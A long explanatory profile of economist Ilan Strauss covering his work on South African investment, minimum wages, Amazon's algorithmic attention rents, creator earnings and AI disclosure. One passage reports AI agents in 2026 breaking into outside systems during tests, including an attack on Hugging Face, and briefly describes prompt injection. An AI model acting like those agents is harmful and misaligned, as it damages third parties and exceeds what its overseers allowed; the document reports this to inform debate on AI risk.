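# Ilan Strauss: an economist's work on development, digital platforms and AI markets

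## Career, training and work on investment and development

Ilan Strauss is a South African economist who studies how large technology companies earn their profits and how much they must reveal about it. He co-directs the AI Disclosures Project, a small research group that studies AI markets, with Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media. Strauss trained in development economics, and until about 2021 he wrote mainly on foreign investment, wages and employment in South Africa and other developing countries.

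His work on digital platforms led him to AI. In 2021 he joined University College London (UCL), where he worked with the economist Mariana Mazzucato on the economic rents of companies such as Amazon. An economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource or firm in its present use, and it usually comes from controlling something scarce. The work at UCL also covered corporate disclosure, the information that companies must publish for investors and regulators, such as the annual Form 10-K in the United States. Both subjects carried over into his work on AI once companies began to sell products built on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions and write.

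Strauss and O'Reilly started their AI project in 2024 at the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a research organisation in New York. According to Social Science Space's *New SSRC Project Aims to Develop AI Principles for Private Sector* (2024), they complained that AI governance concentrated on what models can do and on stopping bad actors, and too little on the risks that arise when companies compete for market share and profit. This concern was close to Strauss's earlier work, in which he had spent years studying who ends up with the income from an investment.

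### Training and posts

According to his curriculum vitae, Strauss earned a bachelor's degree in economics and history at the University of Cape Town (2005 to 2007) and a master's in international development economics at SOAS, University of London (2010 to 2011). He was a consultant economist for the African Development Bank in Tunisia from June 2013 to June 2014. From December 2013 to August 2018 he consulted for UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, where he wrote the Africa section of its *World Investment Report*. He began a doctorate in economics at the New School for Social Research in New York in 2014 and finished it in May 2020. He began teaching macroeconomics at New York University in 2015 and on Rice University's online MBA in 2019. During the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, he assessed its effects on individual countries for the International Labour Organization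 and the African Development Bank.

Strauss joined UCL's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose as a research associate in May 2021. He was its head of digital economy research from June 2022 to May 2024, leading work under Mazzucato that was funded by a $475,000 grant from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic funder. That project produced the theory of how platforms profit from steering users' attention. A $25,000 award from the Economic Security Project paid for his research with the economist Jangho Yang on what large technology companies gain by buying other firms.

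He remains an honorary senior research fellow at UCL and has a visiting post at the University of Johannesburg. Strauss gives the Johannesburg title as visiting professor on his website, but it is probably visiting associate professor, the title listed in his curriculum vitae and in *Ilan Strauss*, a staff profile from his former employer, the SSRC.

### The AI Disclosures Project as an organisation

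Strauss became program director at the Council in June 2024, with O'Reilly as the project's principal investigator. SSRC announced the project publicly on 18 July in *Launching the AI Disclosures Project* (2024). The plan was to develop a framework for disclosure and auditing that could grow into "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles", modeled on the accounting principles companies follow when reporting earnings. Social Science Space reported that the two founders meant to learn from companies already acting responsibly instead of imposing rules from above. A standard developed this way is easier for companies to accept, but it is likely to omit practices that no company has yet adopted.

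Three foundations funded the early work. The Sloan Foundation (2024) lists a $250,000 grant to the Council, with Strauss as investigator, for standards on disclosing and auditing the management practices of AI companies. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024) lists another $150,000 among its 2024 grants. By Strauss's own account, the Omidyar Network gave a further $250,000, which would bring the total to $650,000.

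The founders hired two recent graduates as researchers, Isobel Moure from Barnard College and Sruly Rosenblat from Hunter College. By August 2025, when Strauss reviewed the AI Disclosures Project's first twelve months in *Year One*, the project's emphasis had moved from accounting-style principles towards open protocols, the published rules that let software from different makers work together without anyone's permission.

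Strauss's post at the Council ended on 26 January 2026. He writes in his curriculum vitae that the AI Disclosures Project's work is moving out of the Council, but gives no date. The project's fiscal sponsor is now Code for Science & Society, a US charity, and donations to the project are tax-deductible, according to the project's *Be a part of our mission*. The sponsor's profile, *AI Disclosures Project*, lists O'Reilly, Strauss and Rosenblat as the three staff members. The project lists Sloan's support as running from 2024 to 2025 and gives no end dates for support from Omidyar and McGovern. The Rockefeller Foundation also supported a meeting on AI market standards at Bellagio, Italy, in spring 2026.

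### Profits that leave the country

Strauss's early economics is easiest to understand through balance-of-payments accounting. A country's current account records both its trade with the rest of the world and its investment income, meaning the dividends, interest and branch profits that residents pay to foreign owners and receive from abroad. A country can therefore run a current account deficit even when its trade balances.

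For example, suppose a country exports 100 and imports 100. Foreigners own businesses there worth 200 and take out 8 percent a year, or 16. Residents own businesses abroad worth 100 and bring home 6 percent, or 6. Trade is balanced, so the current account deficit is 10, all of it from investment income. New money from abroad has to cover that deficit, and the investors who provide it will expect a return too. If residents also earned 8 percent, the deficit would still be 8. So 8 of the 10 comes from residents owning less abroad than foreigners own in the country, and the other 2 comes from residents earning a lower return.

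In *Understanding South Africa's current account deficit*, a February 2017 article, Strauss used central bank data to separate investment income paid to direct investors from income paid to other foreign investors. Direct investors hold a lasting stake in a firm, by convention at least a tenth of it. The others buy shares and bonds without such a stake, or make loans and deposits. Between 2004 and 2013, net payments to direct investors made up 40 percent of the annual deficit on average, compared with 20 percent for all other foreign investors and nearly 16 percent for trade. Economists had generally assumed that the other investors received most of the investment income. South African firms also earned roughly 2 percentage points less on their direct investments abroad than foreign firms earned on theirs in South Africa.

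The stock of direct investment in the country was smaller than the stock of other foreign investment, yet by 2013 the payments on it were 60 percent larger. This was partly because the other investors had moved into assets with lower returns. Shares made up 82 percent of foreign portfolio holdings at the end of 2007 but 62 percent five years later, and government bonds accounted for much of the difference. Payments on direct investment had stayed roughly stable relative to its value.

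Some of the recorded direct investment added no productive capacity. When large South African companies such as Old Mutual moved their main listing to London around 1999, their domestic businesses became subsidiaries of a foreign parent, and the country's recorded direct investment liabilities rose sharply. Old Mutual's shareholders were at first still mostly South African, and the company set up a local trust to pay them dividends without sending the money to London and back. Strauss judged the full effect of these relistings on capital flows "nearly impossible to disentangle".

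Strauss still thought foreign direct investment offered perhaps the best way out of the deficit, provided it raised exports and gave owners reasons to reinvest their earnings locally. He regarded the growing trade deficit as the more worrying sign. The 40 percent figure describes the composition of the deficit. It does not show how large the deficit would have been without the investment, because a foreign-owned plant may also export. Strauss left the net effect for further research.

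He also expected the income gap to narrow as South African firms collected returns on their growing holdings abroad. Whether or not it narrowed over the long run, dividends were still affecting the current account in 2022. It swung to a deficit of 1.3 percent of GDP in a single quarter that year, and the central bank attributed this largely to higher dividends from companies with direct investors, according to Engineering News' *South African current account posts shock deficit on dividends*.

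### A minimum wage in a model economy

Also in 2017, the ILO published *The impact of minimum wage increases on the South African economy*, in which Strauss, Isaacs and Capaldo (2017) examined the effects on the economy as a whole. South Africa had separate minimum wages for particular sectors and was in a political debate over a national one, eventually proposed at 20 rand an hour, or about $1.50. Gilad Isaacs directed the National Minimum Wage Research Initiative at the University of the Witwatersrand, and Jeronim Capaldo was an economist at the ILO. The three acknowledge that the paper grew out of work for the Initiative, so Strauss was a contributing researcher to it. The Initiative took part in the debate, and Isaacs and Choga (2019) credit it with an "instrumental" role in bringing about the national minimum wage.

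The authors used the United Nations Global Policy Model, a set of equations estimated from annual data for 1970 to 2013 covering all major economies. They did not feed a minimum wage into it. They made real wages grow faster than productivity until the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, reached a chosen target in 2025. From there the model works as follows:

1. Income moves from profits to wages. Wage earners save less of what they receive, so consumption rises.
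2. Firms have spare capacity and produce more to meet the demand. They also invest more, though lower profit rates hold investment back somewhat.
3. Higher output raises productivity, which keeps down the labour cost of each unit produced and so restrains inflation.
4. Employment follows output, though in South Africa only weakly.

There were three scenarios. In the first, South Africa acted alone. In the second, the government also spent an extra 5 percent of GDP on public investment for seven years. In the third, countries whose labour share had fallen since 2002 restored it at the same time. The results for 2025, compared with a baseline in which the labour share is 42.1 percent, were these:

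| Change from baseline in 2025 | South Africa alone | With public investment | With other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share of GDP (points) | +2.0 | +4.0 | +5.0 |
| GDP (percent) | +1.1 | +2.3 | +2.9 |
| Private consumption, share of GDP (points) | +0.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Private investment, share of GDP (points) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Current account, share of GDP (points) | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
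| Employment rate | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

These effects are small, since a gain of 1.1 percent after ten years adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. Strauss and colleagues interpret the larger gains in the other two scenarios as a sign that public investment and action abroad amplify the policy. The table does not quite support this, because those scenarios also aim at a higher labour share, and the gain in GDP per point of labour share is nearly the same in all three, between 0.55 and 0.58 percent. No run adds the public investment while keeping the target at 2 points, so one cannot tell how much the extra measures contributed.

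Other economists forecast heavy job losses. The National Treasury used a model to estimate losses of 96,000 to 1,168,000 jobs, depending on the wage level, with GDP falling by up to 3.7 percent in the short run and 13 percent in the long run. It declined to publish the model's full details. The University of Cape Town's Development Policy Research Unit, which produced *Investigating the Feasibility of a National Minimum Wage for South Africa* (2016) with a University of Johannesburg centre, estimated losses of roughly 100,000 to 997,000 jobs. A similar study, *National minimum wage in South Africa*, found declines in GDP, employment and welfare.

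All of these used computable general equilibrium models, in which relative prices drive the result. The modeller assumes an elasticity, the percentage by which employment changes when wages rise by 1 percent. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 10 percent rise in wages removes 5 percent of the affected jobs before any further effects. Savings limit investment in these models, so lower profits also reduce investment. Strauss and colleagues objected that such assumptions determine the result in advance. They pointed to the Treasury's mildest case, in which raising the wages of 16 percent of workers by an average of 31 rand eliminates 96,000 jobs. Studies of South Africa's existing sectoral minimum wages had found no discernible effect on employment, except in agriculture.

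The objection is good, but it also applies to the authors' own model. Employment in that model depends on output and hardly at all on the price of labour, so the model allows for few of the job losses that were in dispute. The period used for the estimates also includes more than two decades of apartheid in South Africa. Because the authors did not estimate how a given minimum wage changes total pay, they conceded that they could not recommend a level.

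Seekings and Nattrass (2019) raised a different objection to the macroeconomic case. The countries that advocates cited as successes, including Brazil, had tight labour markets when they raised their minimum wages, while South Africa's was slack. Strauss and his co-authors argued that idle workers and machines allow extra spending to raise output without much inflation, whereas Seekings and Nattrass argued that a surplus of workers makes employers more likely to cut jobs when wages rise. Both could be right, in which case the outcome depends on which effect is larger, and neither type of model was well placed to measure that. The most defensible claim in Strauss's paper is the limited one that a shift of income towards workers need not shrink the economy, but the paper is weak evidence about the effects of any particular wage.

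### Slowing investment, and how to estimate it

Strauss then turned to investment, and lists two papers on the subject with Jangho Yang. "Slowing Investment Rates in Developing Economies" appeared in the *International Review of Financial Analysis* in 2021, and "Testing for secular stagnation in investment rates" in *Structural Change and Economic Dynamics* in 2024. Secular stagnation is the idea that investment and demand can stay weak for many years, much longer than in an ordinary recession.

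Both papers use a Bayesian multilevel model, also known as a hierarchical model. The difficulty it addresses is common in development economics. Many countries have short or unreliable statistics, so a separate estimate for each will be noisy, while a single estimate for all of them hides real differences. A multilevel model estimates the individual countries and the group together, and lets each country borrow information from the rest. In the simplest version, the estimate for a country is

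*w* × (the country's own trend) + (1 − *w*) × (the group's average trend), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

Here *s* is the uncertainty in the country's own figure and τ is how much true trends differ between countries. In another invented example, the group's investment rate falls by 0.2 points a year on average, τ is 0.2, and one country's own data show a fall of 0.8. If that country's data are poor, with *s* at 0.4, its own figure gets a weight *w* of only 0.2 and the estimate is a fall of 0.32. If the data are good, with *s* at 0.1, *w* rises to 0.8 and the estimate is a fall of 0.68.

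In a Bayesian model, the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for every unknown, including τ, and uses the data to narrow it. This gives a probability for each possible trend, so the analyst can estimate how likely it is that investment slowed in most countries or only in a few. The model assumes that the countries are similar enough for data from one to inform estimates for the others. As a result, an exceptional country with poor data will look more ordinary than it is. Strauss used the same kind of model with Isaacs and J. Rosenberg in 2021 to estimate how the pandemic's shock to GDP affected employment in southern Africa.

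### The return to macroeconomics

In 2026 Strauss returned to these questions, this time in relation to AI. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* lists him among 23 researchers in the third intake of the company's institute for studying AI's economic effects. His project, titled "Unfulfilled Promises? Macroeconomic Constraints on AI's Technological Diffusion" in Microsoft's *Introducing our newest AIEI Cohort!*, belongs to a strand on historical parallels. Given his earlier work, the constraints could well be weak investment and weak consumer demand, but that is a guess from the title. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in what the research finds.

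Strauss has also been working on labour's share of income in the United States. On his website, he calculates from the national accounts that pay and benefits fell from 58.4 percent of gross domestic income in 1970 to 51.9 percent in 2024, while corporate profits after tax rose from 7.8 to 14.4 percent. These are working figures, not a published paper, and the level of the labour share depends on how it is defined. An international comparison on the same website puts the US share at 56.8 percent in 2023, the second lowest in the G7.

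Strauss draws particular attention to depreciation, the part of income that covers the wearing out of existing equipment, buildings and software. This money is neither wages nor profit that an owner could spend. Its share of income rose from 12.8 to 16.5 percent, he argues, because firms have shifted towards assets with short lives. If a building and a piece of software each cost 100, a building that lasts fifty years loses 2 a year in value, while software that lasts four years loses 25.

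His figures imply that labour's share of total income excluding depreciation, which nobody receives as income, fell from about 67.0 to 62.2 percent. That is a drop of 4.8 points, compared with 6.5 in the original measure, so depreciation explains roughly a quarter of the fall.

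## How platforms profit from controlling attention

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato set out the UCL project's theory in *Algorithmic Attention Rents*, a 2024 paper in the journal *Data & Policy*. An algorithmic attention rent is the extra profit a platform makes by steering users' attention away from the results that serve them best.

### The theory

The theory builds on the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", which Strauss quotes at length in *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?* (2024). Amazon lists far more products than anyone could compare, so shoppers rely on the order of the list. According to Strauss's summary of the theory paper, 78 percent of Amazon's most-clicked products appear in the first two rows of results, and 32 percent of shoppers buy the first product listed.

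Relying on the order of results makes sense as long as they are organic, meaning the platform ranks them by its own estimate of relevance and not by payment. Once shoppers have the habit, the platform can put something else at the top and keep most of the clicks. It can sell the place to an advertiser or give it to its own product. A social media company can fill it with whatever keeps people scrolling. Users then spend more time looking or settle for something worse. The money comes from the sellers, who once earned a high place by being relevant or cheap and now must pay for it. The three authors expect this power to increase as a platform grows, according to Cambridge Core's *Algorithmic Rents* (2024), an announcement of a public discussion of the paper.

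O'Reilly and Mazzucato had both written about platform rents before. In an essay for O'Reilly Media, O'Reilly compared Amazon's merchants to sharecroppers and borrowed Joseph Schumpeter's point that an innovator's temporary rents can become monopoly rents. Mazzucato (2019) emphasised the value of personal data. She and other co-authors also distinguished "network monopoly rents" from "algorithmic rents", according to The Living Library's *Public value and platform governance*.

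The 2024 theory treats attention, not data, as the scarce resource. Its more useful contribution is probably a benchmark for measuring rents. Because search is free, there is no normal price to use as a baseline, so the theory compares the page a user gets with the page the platform's own organic ranking would have produced.

### A search page in numbers

Suppose 100 people search for a phone cable and each buys one. Fifty buy the first product listed, 30 buy the second and 20 buy the third. Cable A is worth $10 more to a buyer than it costs, B is worth $8 more and C is worth $4 more, so the organic order is A, B, C. Each seller makes $5 per sale. The platform then offers the first place for $90. C buys it, and A and B each move down one place.

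| Cable | Gain to each buyer | Sales in organic order | Sales after C pays | Change in seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 50 | 30 | −$100 |
| B | $8 | 30 | 20 | −$50 |
| C | $4 | 20 | 50 | +$60, after the $90 fee |

The shoppers' total gain falls from $820 to $660, or from $8.20 to $6.60 each. The sellers still make 100 sales in total, but they lose $90 to the platform. Nobody receives the $160 that shoppers lose, because it comes from matching them with worse cables. The platform can ignore this loss unless shoppers leave.

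A could also pay $90 for the first place itself, since it would otherwise lose $100. The page would then look the same as before, and shoppers would lose nothing unless A raised its price to recover the fee, but the platform would still collect $90. Testing only for irrelevant results will therefore miss part of the rent.

### The test on Amazon

In *Behind the clicks*, Rufus Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in Amazon's search results. They used results from more than 2,000 searches on Amazon's marketplace in 2023, along with the three products shoppers clicked most for each search. They estimated how much a product's clicks depended on its relevance, price and quality, and how much on its position in the results. They adjusted each position for its prominence on the screen, because using rank alone would treat every step down the page as equal.

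The first position was an advertisement 80 percent of the time, and typically four of the five most prominent results were advertisements. A product in the least relevant tenth was as likely to be clicked in the most prominent position as one of the five most relevant products was in an average position. Among the most-clicked products, the advertised ones cost 17 percent more than the organic ones and were a third less relevant.

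These last two figures probably overstate the difference between advertisements and organic results in general. An organic product low on the page has to be unusually attractive to get into the top three, whereas an advertisement at the top does not.

In the working-paper version, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023) reported that neither lower relevance nor a higher price significantly swayed shoppers within the top five results. The published version claims only that shoppers are less sensitive to both within those results. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because failing to detect an effect does not show that there is none.

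### Is competition one click away?

Many antitrust scholars would doubt that a rent of this kind could last, because shoppers can switch to another site with almost no effort if Amazon's results get worse. Strauss's slides quote Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading authority on US antitrust law, who points out that someone who bought dish detergent from a large online seller last month can easily buy it elsewhere today. The idea draws on George Stigler's economics of information, in which shoppers search for as long as it is worth the effort, and advertising helps by making search easier.

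In *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents*, Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato (2024) reply that this reasoning suits a world where information is scarce and people can process all of it. Steven Salop had already shown in 1976 that when information takes time or money to obtain, even small firms gain some market power and charge more than the competitive price. Amazon shoppers, however, face more information than they can process, so they satisfice, taking the first option that seems good enough. In the example above, a shopper who stays loses $1.60 on average, but checking another shop could easily take time worth that much. The shopper also never sees the organic page, so has no way of knowing what is missing.

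Strauss and his co-authors draw some of their evidence from the badges Amazon gives to some products. An "Amazon's Choice" badge raises sales by 25 percent, and a "Best Seller" badge raises page views by 45 percent. They conclude that a platform is dominant when it can disregard the full information available to it and still profit. They see Amazon's advertising business, worth $37.7 billion, as a sign that Amazon can do this.

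This explains why people stay on a page, but it does not clearly distinguish a dominant platform from a small one. If satisficing protects the rent, a small online shop could also degrade its results, at least for its existing customers. Strauss seems aware of the difficulty, asking in one slide whether the loss of information is "related to market power" and concluding in another that more competition is unlikely to cure many of the harms. Strauss suggests consumer protection as an alternative.

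### Whether worse rankings harm users

Amazon (2026) defends advertising as a source of information. It says its early rankings favoured products with many reviews and high sales, which hid newer and sometimes better products. For example, it says, people searching for USB cables saw established best-sellers, and advertising introduced them to portable charging banks.

In his slides, Strauss questions whether an advertisement adds any information when the algorithm has already compared everything on offer. His argument is good for established products but weaker for new ones, because a ranking based on past clicks contains little information about a product few people have seen.

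The best evidence on the balance of these effects comes from *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (Yu, 2024). Yu used data on Amazon searches, purchases and advertising bids to estimate a model of shoppers, sellers and the platform, then simulated the market without the advertising. Shoppers and sellers could benefit if Amazon's sales commission stayed fixed, but they lost if Amazon reset it in its own interest. This supports the view that Amazon has power over its sellers. It also counts against limiting advertisements alone, because Amazon could recover the money through another fee.

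The benchmark is also a problem, since nobody outside the company observes the ideal ranking. Discussing tests for whether Amazon favours its own brands, Waldfogel (2024) similarly argues that products differ in ways researchers cannot see, so a seemingly worse product may deserve its high rank. An advertisement that scores badly on relevance may also deserve its position. Waldfogel considers changes over time easier to measure than levels, provided the hidden qualities do not change abruptly.

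Even Amazon's own estimates of relevance can differ. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings* reports that 63.9 percent of the picks by Amazon's shopping assistant fell outside the top ten organic results. The data came from a vendor that helps sellers appear in AI recommendations.

Users could also click on higher-ranked results for harmless reasons. Glick, Richards, Sapozhnikov and Seabright found that a website's rank on a search engine affects clicks over and above its relevance, mainly because users trust the search engine's judgement. Following a ranking that is usually right saves them effort. But in the theory, platforms exploit this same trust, so the finding fits either account. Whether this is harmful depends on how much worse the top results are than the ones they displaced, and *Behind the clicks* can show that only as well as its relevance measure allows.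 A trial that randomly hid advertisements from some shoppers, then tracked what they bought and returned, would provide much better evidence.

### The cases against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is pursuing two cases that bear on the theory. In the first, a monopoly case it filed against Amazon in September 2023, it alleged among other things that the company had replaced relevant organic results with paid advertisements. According to Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, the latest filings mostly concern Amazon's pricing rules, which the FTC and its partner states blame for more than $11 billion a year in higher prices. Both sides answered each other's pretrial motions on 25 November 2026, and replies are due on 23 December. Judge John Chun is to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute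 over whether to keep that date, so it could slip.

The second case is entirely about advertising. On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion through the way it set prices, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. In November they also alleged that Amazon had raised some prices by as much as 250 percent, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*. If Amazon did this and advertisers stayed, that would be good evidence that sellers have to pay to be seen, but little evidence about whether shoppers get worse results.

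Amazon denies harming either group. It says the cost of a click on its main search advertisements stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, adjusted for inflation. It also says that about 92 percent of the advertisements it places are not from the highest bidder, because it weighs relevance as well as price, and estimates that shoppers are 58 percent more likely to see advertisements they would consider clicking than if the highest bid always won. These figures compare ways of choosing advertisements, but Amazon gives none comparing a page that has advertisements with the organic page, which is the comparison used in the theory.

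### What creators earn

Amazon complained that popular products crowded out new ones in its early rankings, and Strauss's next study starts from a similar concern. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato, 2025) examined whether social media platforms concentrate income among creators who are already popular.

They used earnings from Patreon, a site where fans pay creators a subscription. Patreon does little to help fans discover creators, so most creators bring an audience from elsewhere. The researchers bought data for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024, and kept creators who earned more than $10 a month and used at most one outside platform. They count 104,719 creators, but their counts by platform add up to 201,079, perhaps because many creators appear in more than one year. About a third of the earnings in the full data were missing, and the researchers estimated these mainly from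 subscriber numbers.

Earnings above a low threshold followed a power law, in which the density of creators earning an amount *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), with an estimated α of about 2. Economists more often quote the tail exponent, α − 1, which describes the share of people earning more than *x*. Here it is about 1, so the number of creators earning above a given amount falls to about a tenth when that amount rises tenfold. If 10,000 creators earn at least $100, about 1,000 earn at least $1,000.

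The paper puts inequality in creators' earnings close to that in capital income, for which it gives an exponent of 1.5. If 1.5 is a tail exponent, as is usual in economics, it corresponds to an α of 2.5, which would make creators' earnings more unequal than capital income.

The choice of exponent also affects how to interpret the largest change in the study, a fall in α among Instagram creators from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. For a tail exponent ζ above 1, the top 1 percent's share of earnings is

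0.01^(1 − 1/ζ).

Mistaking α for the tail exponent would give a rise in the top 1 percent's share from 9 to 12 percent. The actual tail exponents are 1.1 and 0.84. An exponent of 1.1 gives a share of 66 percent. The formula fails for 0.84 because a distribution with a tail exponent below 1 has no finite average, and the top 1 percent's share approaches 100 percent as the number of creators grows.

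Real earnings have a ceiling, however. The best-paid Instagram creator in the data made $60,391 in a month, and the power law applies above a threshold of between $26 and $70 on most platforms. If earnings are capped at 1,200 times the threshold, the top 1 percent's share rises from about 33 to 38 percent. These shares cover only creators above the threshold, who are roughly two-fifths of those on Instagram. The rise is also uncertain, because the 2024 Instagram estimate is one of the few for which different statistical methods give conflicting results.

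| Creators' platform, 2024 | α | Median monthly earnings | Mean monthly earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1.80 | $43 | $243 |
| Instagram | 1.84 | $53 | $216 |
| Twitch | 1.93 | $42 | $236 |
| Facebook | 1.94 | $44 | $146 |
| Patreon only | 2.24 | $55 | $307 |
| Twitter/X | 2.35 | $72 | $399 |

Strauss and colleagues argue that platforms with more concentrated earnings have a weaker "middle class" of creators. The pattern depends heavily on the last two rows. Among the first four platforms, Instagram has the second most concentrated earnings but the highest median. Twitter/X is unusual because 58 percent of its creators in the 2024 sample made adult content, and Strauss and colleagues accept that these creators' fans may simply be more willing to pay.

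To explain the power law, the paper uses a model in which each new viewer goes to a random creator with probability γ, and otherwise to creators in proportion to their existing audience. This gives α = 1 + 1/(1 − γ). If viewers choose only by popularity, γ is 0 and α is 2. If a fifth of viewers go to random creators, α is 2.25, about the level for creators who use only Patreon. But four of the six platforms have an α below 2, which the model can't produce with any value of γ.

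One possible explanation is that popular creators persuade a larger share of their viewers to pay. If earnings rise with attention to the power 1 + β, the tail exponent of earnings is that of attention divided by 1 + β. If the exponent for attention is 1, the model's limit, a β of only 0.19 produces Instagram's earnings exponent of 0.84. The algorithm would then account for some of the concentration and fans' spending for the rest. The paper makes the general point too, and cautions that its data cannot separate the two or establish that algorithms are the cause.

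### Patents built and patents bought

Strauss and Yang also studied another possible source of platform power, the technology the companies own. They traced all the patents ultimately owned by Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft from 2000 to 2022, including those that came with companies they bought. At least 10 to 13 percent were acquired from outside, according to Strauss's summary. Acquisitions probably contribute more than this, because the firms also develop new inventions from technology they have bought.

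That share is not unusual. *Mapping Firms' Locations in Technological Space* (2019) reports that 11.4 percent of patents in an older and broader sample of firms came from mergers and acquisitions. Citations are stronger evidence that acquisitions mattered, because later patents cite the acquired patents more often than those the five firms developed themselves. Strauss and Yang interpret this as a sign that the firms sought out highly productive technology. The citations do not show that the technology did better under its new owners, since a large firm can wait to see which inventions succeed before buying them.

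Patent counts may also become a poorer guide to how these firms expand. Each of the five bought between 9 and 39 companies in 2014 but no more than 5 in 2024, according to *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025). Over the same period, the number of companies Amazon invested in each year rose from 12 to 227. Such investments can give a firm influence over a company without transferring its patents.

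## What AI companies do with other people's content, and which risks they study

### Where the harm comes from

Strauss's view of AI risk grew out of his work on platforms. O'Reilly, Strauss, Mazzucato and Rock (2024) wrote *To Better Forecast AI, We Need to Learn Where Its Money Is Pointing*, which first appeared in The Conversation as "To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money". They began with David Collingridge's argument that nobody can reliably predict the harms of a new technology, but made one exception. A company may profit most by using its AI in ways that are bad for society, and outsiders can often see that incentive before the harm occurs.

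Their example was Amazon, which sold more of its results page to advertisers as growth slowed. They expected AI companies to face the same temptation. They also thought more was at stake with AI, because it influences how people think and express themselves as well as what they see.

In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) wrote that the "logic of market competition, not rogue models" drives the risks that companies should disclose. They described AI companions and endless feeds of generated video as successors to social media, which began by connecting people and ended up trying to keep them scrolling. They conceded that disclosure would not fix every AI risk.

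Many AI safety researchers think the larger danger is a capable but misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system could do great harm regardless of who owned it or how the owner made money. This view gained support in 2026, when AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, entered outside computer systems during tests. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), investigators from Redwood Research and METR, two AI safety organisations, estimated that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The wider incident involved about 1,200 agents, which sent one another over 70,000 messages and files.

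OpenAI had no obvious way to profit from attacking Hugging Face, so its financial incentives would not have predicted the attack. The attack is therefore good evidence against the claim that rogue models pose no risk. Commercial pressure could still be harmful, since a company racing its competitors may test its agents sooner and contain them less carefully. The investigators made some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. People who worry about misaligned agents need much the same records from companies as Strauss does.

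Strauss and O'Reilly have since written more about agents. In May 2026 they introduced an essay by Rodriguez (2026) with a list of things agents lack, including reliable identities, spending limits and rules for delegating tasks. They wanted common standards for these before companies built competing products. *Dangerously Skip Permissions*, an earlier post in the project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. It quoted a British cyber security official who thinks there may never be a proper fix. This technical danger would exist even if nobody were selling agents. Both pieces emphasize shared rules and infrastructure as the remedy more than changes to models' goals.

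Both views can be right about what can go wrong, but they conflict over which problem deserves more of the limited time and money for research. One of Strauss's 2025 studies was about that question.

### Which risks companies write about

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An OpenAI model classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research and sorted these into eight categories.

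The companies' safety research focused on testing and on alignment, which means training models to behave as intended. Both mostly happen before a system is deployed to customers. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

The study's best-known figure is that only 4 percent of corporate papers cover high-risk areas of deployment. It came from a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts, and is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers. The researchers divided each paper among institutions according to its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, there were 1,527 corporate papers and 3,578 academic ones.

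| Area | Corporate papers | Share of corporate total | Academic papers | Share of academic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
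| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |
| All areas, as reported | 67 | 4% | 217 | 6% |

The companies published proportionally less than the universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, and twice as much on accuracy. The two groups differed little in the other areas. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16 percent compared with 12 percent.

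The 4 percent is a rough figure because it comes from a keyword search. The medical list included "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so the search could miss a paper that mentioned only patients or diagnoses. It also caught papers that had little to do with risk, as only 18 percent of the finance papers and 26 percent of the medical ones counted as safety research. The project's announcement, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), claimed that only 4 percent of papers address real-world deployment impacts, a broader claim than a keyword search can support.

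Published papers are also an incomplete guide to what companies study. The sample left out system cards, in which companies describe the tests they ran on a new model. Companies can study their own users' conversations without publishing anything, and Strauss and his co-authors cite a report that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. A low count could therefore mean that companies neglect a risk or that they keep the work private. The authors conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but their data don't support so strong a claim. They mainly recommend that companies give outside researchers access to records from deployed systems, which would be justified even if they had shown only that the public knows too little.

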